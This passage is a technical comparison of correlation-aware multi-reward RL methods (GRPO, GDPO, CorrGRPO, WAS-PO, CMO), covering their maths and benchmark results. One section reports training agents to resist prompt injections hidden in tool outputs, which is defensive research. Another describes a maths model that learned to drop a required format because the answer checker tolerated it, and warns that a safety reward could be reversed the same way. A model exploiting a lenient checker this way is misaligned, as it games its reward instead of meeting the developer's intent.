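If the raw scales are arbitrary, as with self-certainty, the developer probably didn't choose the weights with raw points in mind, and normalization is a sensible way to give the weights a meaning. If the developer chose the weights to set a specific trade-off, for example by deciding that a correct answer is worth ten points of format, GDPO will replace it with a different trade-off on each prompt. When a reward varies only by tiny amounts, rounding it or replacing it with a yes/no threshold prevents GDPO from magnifying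 differences that nobody would notice.

A useful baseline between GRPO and GDPO is to measure each reward's typical within-group standard deviation before training, divide the reward by that fixed number, and then run GRPO. This removes arbitrary differences in scale but keeps the rewards' relative weights the same on every prompt. If this baseline performs as well as GDPO, then GDPO's benefit came from better weights rather than from normalizing each reward within each group.

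Liu and colleagues varied the weight on length in their maths experiments and report that GDPO balanced accuracy and length better than GRPO at every weight. This is evidence that GDPO's benefit doesn't come only from a lucky choice of weights. But they never weighted length more heavily than correctness. Once the model rarely breaks the length limit, GDPO in effect makes length count for more than correctness, so GRPO with a larger length weight is still worth testing.

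## Correcting the training signal for correlation

GDPO puts each reward on its own scale but ignores the correlations between rewards. Three methods from 2026 use those correlations to change the training signal, and they address different problems. CorrGRPO adjusts the size of the update for each prompt. WAS-PO adjusts each reward's weight to account for the variation it shares with the others. Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization (CMO), which trains image models, gives extra weight to requested concepts that tend to be missing when others are present.

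### The covariances in GRPO's denominator

GRPO's denominator is the standard deviation of the totals in a group. Suppose there are two rewards, with their weights already included, and let d1 and d2 be the distances of one output's scores from their group means. The output's total is then d1 + d2 above the mean total, and

(d1 + d2)² = d1² + d2² + 2 d1 d2

Averaging over the group turns the squares into the two variances and d1 d2 into the covariance. The same expansion with any number of rewards gives

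variance of R = the sum of cov(rj, rk) over every j and k

where the covariance of a reward with itself is its variance. This holds exactly for every group, however small, as long as all the variances and covariances use the same divisor. Positive covariances enlarge the denominator and shrink the advantages, and negative ones do the opposite.

Hu and colleagues object that this denominator mixes dependence with scale. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so a reward that varies ten times as much as another contributes a variance a hundred times as large. In their example, four outputs receive three rewards. The first two have a correlation of 0.98 with each other and only 0.11 with the third, but the third varies on a much larger scale. Its variance of 14.17 makes up 91.1% of the sum of all the covariances, which is 15.55. If the first two rewards became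 unrelated, GRPO's advantages for the same totals would grow by only about 1%.

CorrGRPO replaces each covariance in the denominator with the corresponding correlation:

advantage = (R − mean of R) / √(the sum of all correlations)

Each reward that varies adds 1 to the sum, for its correlation with itself, and each pair of rewards adds twice its correlation. The sum in the example is 5.39. If the first two rewards were uncorrelated, the sum would fall to 3.44 and the advantages would grow by 25%.

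### What changes and what stays the same

CorrGRPO does not change each output's total reward, so it multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by the same positive number. This preserves the ranking within the group and the ratios between advantages. A reward that dominates the totals because of its scale therefore still dominates the choice between outputs. The method does change how much each prompt counts relative to others, and how much the rewards count relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

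In the example of the four answers about minutes in three and a half days, correctness had a weight of 1 and brevity 0.5, and the two rewards had a correlation of −0.58. The four entries of their correlation matrix add up to 2 − 1.15 = 0.85, and the square root of that is 0.92. The right, short answer scored half a point above the mean, and dividing by 0.92 gives it an advantage of 0.54, compared with 1.22 under GRPO. The wrong, short answer gets −0.54.

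If the developer multiplies both weights by ten, GRPO's advantages remain ±1.22 because the denominator grows as much as the numerator. CorrGRPO's advantages become ±5.4 because correlations do not depend on scale, so the overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. An optimizer such as Adam, which divides gradients by their recent size, cancels much of a constant factor, but the balance between the reward and the drift penalty still changes.

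When only one reward varies in a group, the sum of correlations is 1 and CorrGRPO only subtracts the mean, as do the versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation. Suppose the programs for one coding problem differ only in whether they pass the tests, worth 0.60, and those for another differ only in format, worth 0.05. If the same number of programs succeed in each group, GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, while CorrGRPO makes the first group's twelve times larger. This could well help a coding model, but the benefit would come from no longer magnifying small differences, not from accounting for correlation. Comparing CorrGRPO with GRPO without the division would show how much the correlations add, but the baselines for coding were ordinary GRPO and GDPO.

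Strong conflict between rewards can bring the new denominator close to zero. Suppose two of the four answers are right and long and the other two are wrong and short, with weights of 1 and 0.5 again. The correlation is −1, so the correlations add up to zero, although the totals still differ by half a point. The published code adds 0.000001 before taking the square root, which gives a denominator of 0.001 and advantages of ±250, compared with ±0.87 under GRPO. Capping the size of the gradient would reduce the effect somewhat, but this prompt would still outweigh the rest of the batch. Two yes/no rewards with equal weights avoid the problem, because every answer has the same total when the rewards are perfectly opposed. Perfect negative correlations are common enough in groups of four that a developer using unequal weights should set a higher minimum for the denominator.

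### CorrGRPO on code, tools and agents

With the seven coding rewards, CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate over four benchmarks at every model size. It beat GRPO by 2.1, 0.8, 2.3 and 4.2 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. The table shows results on the 228 test problems from the dataset used for training, with GRPO's result listed before CorrGRPO's.

| Model size | Passed all tests | Ran without an error |
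|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.07%, 3.95% | 87.72%, 89.04% |
| 1.5B | 6.58%, 8.77% | 84.21%, 86.84% |
| 3B | 12.28%, 14.47% | 83.77%, 81.58% |
| 7B | 15.79%, 24.12% | 85.53%, 80.70% |

The gains in passing are 2, 5, 5 and 19 problems, so only the largest model's gain is clearly more than a few programs passing by luck. That model also produced more programs that crashed than the one trained with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the 1.5B model scored 10.3% with CorrGRPO and 13.1% with GRPO.

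Other changes to the training method achieved much of the 7B gain without using correlations. DAPO and CISPO, two variants of GRPO that limit updates differently, averaged 50.7% and 50.3% over the four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 51.5% for CorrGRPO. Hu and colleagues also added the correlation denominator to three methods, which raised the average by 1.3 points for CISPO and 0.2 for DAPO but lowered it by 0.7 for GDPO. LiveCodeBench scores fell in all three combinations.

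For tool calling, the rewards covered function names, parameter names, parameter values and format. CorrGRPO increased the share of completely correct calls for all three models tested, from 63.4% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 57.8% to 59.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 62.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3-8B. Only 71 of the test examples needed a call, so the gains amount to three more correct examples for Qwen2.5-7B and one more for each of the other models. API-Bank, a separate benchmark, provides better evidence, with average gains of 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 points over GRPO. Some partial scores fell, including Qwen2.5-7B's function-name score, which was 97.7% with GRPO and 95.1% with CorrGRPO.

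The largest gains came from training agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. The joint score counts a completed task only if the attack fails. The models were trained in AgentDojo, and Agent Security Bench provided a new environment for testing them. Each cell gives the joint score before training, after training with GRPO, and after training with CorrGRPO.

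| Model | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.0%, 60.1%, 89.6% | 6.1%, 14.9%, 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7%, 84.5%, 86.0% | 42.0%, 31.4%, 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4%, 80.3%, 79.6% | 49.6%, 57.4%, 58.6% |

On InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded less often with CorrGRPO than with GRPO for every model. On AgentDojo, the two Qwen2.5 models became slightly less secure, with successful attacks rising from none to six out of 390 for the 3B model and from one to five for the 7B model. On Agent Security Bench tasks without an attack, the 7B model succeeded 64.8% of the time before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. Much of CorrGRPO's advantage on that benchmark therefore came from the model losing less ability.

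Correlation is unlikely to explain these differences. The two training rewards, one for completing the task and one for resisting the attack, were each 0 or 1 and weighted equally. Each group had four outputs, so any reward that varied within a group had a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58. If both rewards have the same standard deviation σ, GRPO divides by σ√(2 + 2ρ) and CorrGRPO by √(2 + 2ρ), so CorrGRPO's advantages are σ times GRPO's. If one standard deviation is 0.50 and the other 0.58, the factor is about 0.54. CorrGRPO therefore roughly halved every group's advantages, whatever the correlation, which almost doubled the relative strength of the drift penalty.

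The 30-point gain for the 3B model must come from this weaker reward signal or from chance differences between runs. A GRPO run with about half the learning rate and twice the drift penalty would be a suitable control. Hu and colleagues suggest that CorrGRPO helps because the model's outputs stay varied for longer, which lets it explore more. Smaller updates could have the same effect.

### Three meanings of a weight

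WAS-PO starts from the double counting of variation that rewards share. Take the earlier pair of standardized rewards, with a correlation of 0.6 and weights of 1 and 0.5. Whitening replaces them with two uncorrelated components, each with a variance of 1:

c1 = 1.19 r1 − 0.40 r2

c2 = −0.40 r1 + 1.19 r2

Many transformations would remove the correlation. Olaleye and colleagues use ZCA whitening, which keeps each component as close as possible to its own reward. The ordinary sum r1 + 0.5 r2 equals 1.11 c1 + 0.79 c2, where c1 and c2 are the components. They call 1.11 and 0.79 the effective weights. The second effective weight is 71% of the first, even though r2 has only half the weight of r1 in the ordinary sum. WAS-PO instead uses the sum c1 + 0.5 c2, which equals 0.99 r1 + 0.20 r2.

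Whether that is a correction depends on what the developer meant by 1 and 0.5. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three meanings, which lead to different multipliers in this example. The table applies to raw rewards with equal standard deviations.

| What the weights describe | Multiplier on r1 | Multiplier on r2 |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a point of each raw reward | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The influence of each uncorrelated component | 0.99 | 0.20 |
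| The covariance of the total with each reward | 1.09 | −0.16 |

They choose the middle meaning so that a small weight on length does not grow just because length rises with accuracy. This is a reasonable aim, but developers rarely have preferences about the whitened components c1 and c2. A person can compare two answers and decide how much extra accuracy would make up for a longer reply, but can't inspect an answer's accuracy minus 40% of its length score. The components also change during training as the correlation changes, so the same weights represent a different trade-off at step 500 than at step 10. A developer who chose the weights by comparing outputs was weighing the raw rewards and doesn't need whitening.

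At each training step, WAS-PO works as follows:

1. Standardize each reward over the whole batch.
2. Compute the correlations in the batch and mix them into a running estimate.
3. Use the running estimate to whiten the standardized rewards.
4. Multiply the components by the chosen weights and add them.
5. Standardize the results over the batch and use them as advantages.

### When whitening reverses a reward

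The multiplier on a reward can fall below zero, and training then pushes that reward down. To find out when this happens with weights a and b, where a is larger, split the weighted sum into the sum and the difference of the two standardized rewards:

a r1 + b r2 = (a + b)/2 × (r1 + r2) + (a − b)/2 × (r1 − r2)

The variance of r1 + r2 is 2(1 + ρ), and that of r1 − r2 is 2(1 − ρ). Whitening divides the sum by √(1 + ρ) and the difference by √(1 − ρ), which gives both a variance of 2, as they would have without any correlation. When two rewards overlap heavily, their difference hardly varies, so whitening magnifies it. Because r2 enters the difference with a minus sign, its multiplier becomes

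(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

This is negative when the second fraction is larger than the first. Squaring both and clearing the denominators gives (a − b)²(1 + ρ) > (a + b)²(1 − ρ), which simplifies to

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.25 = 0.80. For weights of 1 and 0.3, it is 0.6/1.09 = 0.55. The more unequal the weights, the less overlap it takes to reverse the reward with the smaller weight. If the weights are equal, the threshold is 1, so neither reward reverses.

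This reversal explains why Olaleye and colleagues' maths model, trained with WAS-PO, learned to leave out the required format. The weights were 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the format, and the correlation between the two rewards started at about 0.98. This gives multipliers of 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets a higher advantage than one in the right format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500. Accuracy rose from 68% to 81% over the run, but GDPO reached 86% and kept the format.

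The model could leave out the required phrase without losing accuracy because the answer checker accepted the last number in the reply when it found no marked answer. The running estimate of the correlation then changed so slowly that the reversal continued after the rewards had separated. The estimate could not fall below 0.55 before step 58 unless later batches had negative correlations. If later batches had a correlation of 0.4, it would have taken about 135 steps to fall below that level.

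Both rewards in this run measured what they were supposed to, but the way WAS-PO combined them was faulty. The same could happen to a safety reward that overlaps with a more heavily weighted helpfulness reward, so Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless its multiplier cannot be negative.

### Training gains without held-out gains

On tool calling with three or four rewards, WAS-PO had a higher training score than GDPO but did not produce more accurate models. In the table, GDPO comes first and WAS-PO second.

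| Rewards | Training score | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985, 0.970 | 0.474, 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089, 1.130 | 0.446, 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257, 1.306 | 0.516, 0.486 |

WAS-PO's training score was higher than GDPO's in all seven pairs of runs with three rewards, by an average of 3.8%, and in all three pairs with four rewards, by 3.9%. The small difference in held-out accuracy with three rewards could be chance. With four rewards, WAS-PO's held-out accuracy was 0.03 lower, but this comparison has only two runs per method, although both of WAS-PO's scores were below both of GDPO's.

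The gain in training score is not evidence that whitening applied the chosen weights better, because the score is the weighted sum of the raw rewards, which is not the objective WAS-PO maximizes. Based on the average correlations from the runs, WAS-PO multiplied the standardized rewards by 1.05 for accuracy, 0.30 for format and −0.15 for length, whereas the developers had chosen weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3. With four rewards, the multipliers on length and structure were both negative.

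Only outputs with an accuracy score above zero received the secondary rewards, so a shift towards accuracy could raise all the rewards at once. In the four-reward runs, these outputs made up an average of 87.1% of outputs over training with WAS-PO and 83.3% with GDPO. WAS-PO may also have benefited from standardizing over the batch, which avoids magnifying tiny differences in length within a group.

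The experiment cannot separate these explanations. WAS-PO differs from GDPO by standardizing over the batch instead of within each group, and by whitening. The necessary control standardizes over the batch without whitening, but the team trained it only with two rewards, not with the three or four where WAS-PO had its gains. In three runs with two rewards, the control scored 0.965, WAS-PO 0.972 and GDPO 0.986. This suggests that batch standardization caused WAS-PO's lower score with two rewards, although the 0.007 difference between the two batch methods is about as large as the difference between repeats of the same run.

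The estimated correlation between two of the secondary rewards also reached 1.000 at times. The model did not collapse as it did in the maths run, probably because the length reward hardly varied among the outputs that earned it. A reversal does the most damage when the model can lose the whole reward without lowering the others.

A related method also whitens the rewards but gives them equal weights. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, describe how the Chinese company Meituan used it to train its LongCat-Flash model on maths, code, instruction following and general writing. Each task has its own two or three rewards, and the method whitens each task's rewards separately. It estimates the correlations for five steps before it starts using them. Bai, Liu and colleagues whiten the rewards because,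 they say, positively correlated rewards count the same variation twice, while conflicting ones cancel useful variation. But if two qualities are equally valuable and an output gains as much on one as it loses on the other, the rewards should cancel.

With equal weights, whitening cannot make a reward's multiplier negative when there are two rewards, but it can when there are three. Suppose one reward has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others, which are uncorrelated with each other. Whitening then gives the shared reward a multiplier of −1.21 and the others 2.07 each. The writing task is the one most worth checking for this, because Bai and colleagues note that its general preference score can correlate with both of its other rewards, length and a checklist of requirements.

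### Weighting image concepts by correlation

CMO is designed for image prompts in which every concept is equally necessary, such as a grey spider next to three hammers. Wi and colleagues generate 16 images per prompt, score each concept in each image and standardize the scores within the group, as in GDPO. For each concept k, they then calculate αk, its average correlation with the other concepts, and set

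weight of concept k = e^(1 − αk) / the sum of e^(1 − αn) over all concepts n

This is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between concepts 1 and 2, −0.4 between 1 and 3, and −0.2 between 2 and 3.

| Concept | Average correlation | e^(1 − α) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1 | 2.46 | 0.29 |
| 2 | (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
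| 3 | (−0.4 − 0.2)/2 = −0.3 | 3.67 | 0.44 |

Concept 3 conflicts with the other two and gets the most weight. No weight can be negative, so CMO cannot reverse a reward. A temperature setting controls how much the weights differ. The table uses a temperature of 1, but 0.5 worked best in tests and would change the weights to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55.

Training FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with the complete method raised the share of images that contained everything in a two-concept prompt from 66.5% to 84.1%. For eight concepts, the share rose from 3.7% to 18.8%, slightly above the 17.5% of Qwen-Image, a strong competing model. On GenEval 2, which also tests combinations of concepts, the score for whole prompts rose from 17.1 to 34.0. The average on T2I-CompBench, which covers colours, shapes, positions and numbers, rose from 0.487 to 0.596. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead raised that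 average from 0.524 to 0.614.

Better training data explains more of the improvement than the correlation weights do. An ablation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | Images with every concept | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 72.0% |
| Separate rewards, standard data | 27.1% | 74.1% |
| Plus single-attribute prompts | 33.1% | 77.5% |
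| Plus multi-concept prompts | 35.3% | 79.9% |
| Plus correlation weights | 39.1% | 81.3% |

The new prompts added 8.2 percentage points to the share of complete images. The correlation weights added 3.8, which is smaller but still useful. This comparison isolates the effect of using correlations better than the evidence for CorrGRPO or WAS-PO does.

The method needs large groups. The share of complete images fell to 29.3% with eight images per prompt instead of 16, and training collapsed with four. Smaller groups make both the correlations and the standardized rewards noisier, so these runs do not show which of the two caused the worse results.

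Images from the trained Stable Diffusion model also scored slightly worse on some measures. An aesthetic score fell from 5.82 to 5.65, and DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 3.83. But ImageReward, which predicts human preference from the image and prompt, rose from 0.85 to 1.18.

### Does a low correlation mean a difficult concept?

Low average correlation is a better sign of conflict between concepts than of difficulty, though Wi and colleagues use it to identify difficult concepts. An easy concept that appears in 15 of 16 images and a hard one that appears in 2 of 16 both have an average correlation of zero if each is unrelated to everything else in the prompt.

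Difficult concepts that depend on each other can even get less weight than an easy one. Suppose a spider and its web appear together in 2 of 16 images and never separately, while a grey background appears in 8 images, including one with the spider. The spider and the web have a correlation of 1, and both have a correlation of zero with the background. The weights are 0.27 each for the spider and the web, and 0.45 for the background, the easiest of the three. Standardizing the scores gives some extra influence to rare successes, but here the correlation weights reduce that influence.

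The method does not help with the hardest concepts. If none of the 16 images contains the spider, the spider's reward is constant, and the method assigns it the maximum average correlation and therefore the lowest weight. A larger weight would not help either, because there is no successful image to learn from.

With two concepts, the weights are always equal as long as both rewards vary, because each concept's average correlation is its correlation with the other. The largest measured gains come from prompts with more concepts, where the weights can differ. Chance still has a noticeable effect there, since a correlation estimated from 16 independent images has a standard error of about 0.25 when the true value is zero.

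A concept's failure rate would measure difficulty more directly. The ablation compares correlation weights with no reweighting, so it does not show that they work better than weights based on failure rates. A straightforward test would be to train a model with each type of weight and compare the share of complete images.

### Overlap and conflict compared

CorrGRPO makes smaller updates when rewards overlap and larger ones when they conflict, but it does not remove double counting. If three copies of helpfulness outweigh safety in the totals, they still do after the group's advantages shrink. WAS-PO reduces the influence of duplicates but may reverse the one with the smallest weight. CMO gives less weight to concepts that appear together and more to those that conflict.

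When rewards conflict, WAS-PO brings unequal weights closer together. If the correlation between the rewards weighted 1 and 0.5 were −0.6 instead of 0.6, the multipliers would be 1.38 and 0.99, so the second reward would count 71% as much as the first instead of 50%. This favours outputs that do well on both. If the developer meant the weights to apply to the rewards themselves, it also gives the lower-weighted quality more influence than intended.

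The table compares the methods using the three correlations from the CMO example, assuming the three rewards are standardized and the developer weights them equally. Each method's multipliers are scaled to add up to 1.

| Method | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrGRPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| WAS-PO | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| CMO | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Here the overlap and the conflicts cancel in CorrGRPO's denominator (0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0), so the updates are the same size as for three unrelated rewards. WAS-PO and CMO both give more weight to the reward that conflicts with the others, but differ in the weights they give the other two.

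All three methods still compute the advantages within a group from a weighted sum of the separate rewards, so they don't replace a gate or a product when one quality is worthless without another.

### What to log during a run

A rising training score can hide a reversed reward or a few enormous updates, so the developer needs separate records of the following:

| Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
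| Average of each reward, before and after any gate | A reward the developer wants to raise keeps falling |
| Multiplier applied to each reward | A negative value, or one far from the chosen weight |
| Correlations in new batches and in the running estimate | The estimate stays high after the rewards have separated |
| Size of the denominator and the largest advantage | One prompt outweighs the rest of the batch |
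| Share of groups in which each reward is constant | Many of the correlations are default values |
| Joint success rate on held-out prompts | It stays flat while the training score rises |

Bai and colleagues propose a measure of whether a few outputs dominate the update for a prompt. They divide the absolute value of each advantage by the sum of the absolute values in the group, which gives each output a share p. In a group of n outputs, the effective participation is 1/(n × the sum of p²). It equals 1 when all the advantages have the same absolute value. For GRPO's advantages of 0, 0, −1.22 and +1.22, it is 0.5, because half the outputs supply the whole update. This measure would not detect one prompt that dominates a batch, so the developer also needs to compare the size of the advantages between prompts.

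A negative multiplier is worth investigating, but it does not always lead to collapse. Olaleye and colleagues divide the size of the most negative multiplier by the largest positive one. This ratio was 0.69 at the start of the failed maths run, yet worst-case estimates were higher for the three- and four-reward runs that did not collapse, at 1.01 and 0.82. The researchers therefore give no safe limit. They suggest replacing negative multipliers with zero, or switching off whitening when the average of a reversed reward keeps falling, though neither safeguard has been tested. Merging near-duplicate rewards before training removes the main cause.

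A matching control run takes more compute but is the best way to find out whether correcting for correlation helps. For each of the three methods, the developer can set all correlations between different rewards to zero and leave everything else unchanged. WAS-PO then becomes a weighted sum of rewards standardized over the batch, CMO gives equal weights to all the concepts that vary, and CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the number of rewards that vary in the group. The developer can compare each method with its control on held-out prompts, over several runs, to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the method's other changes.
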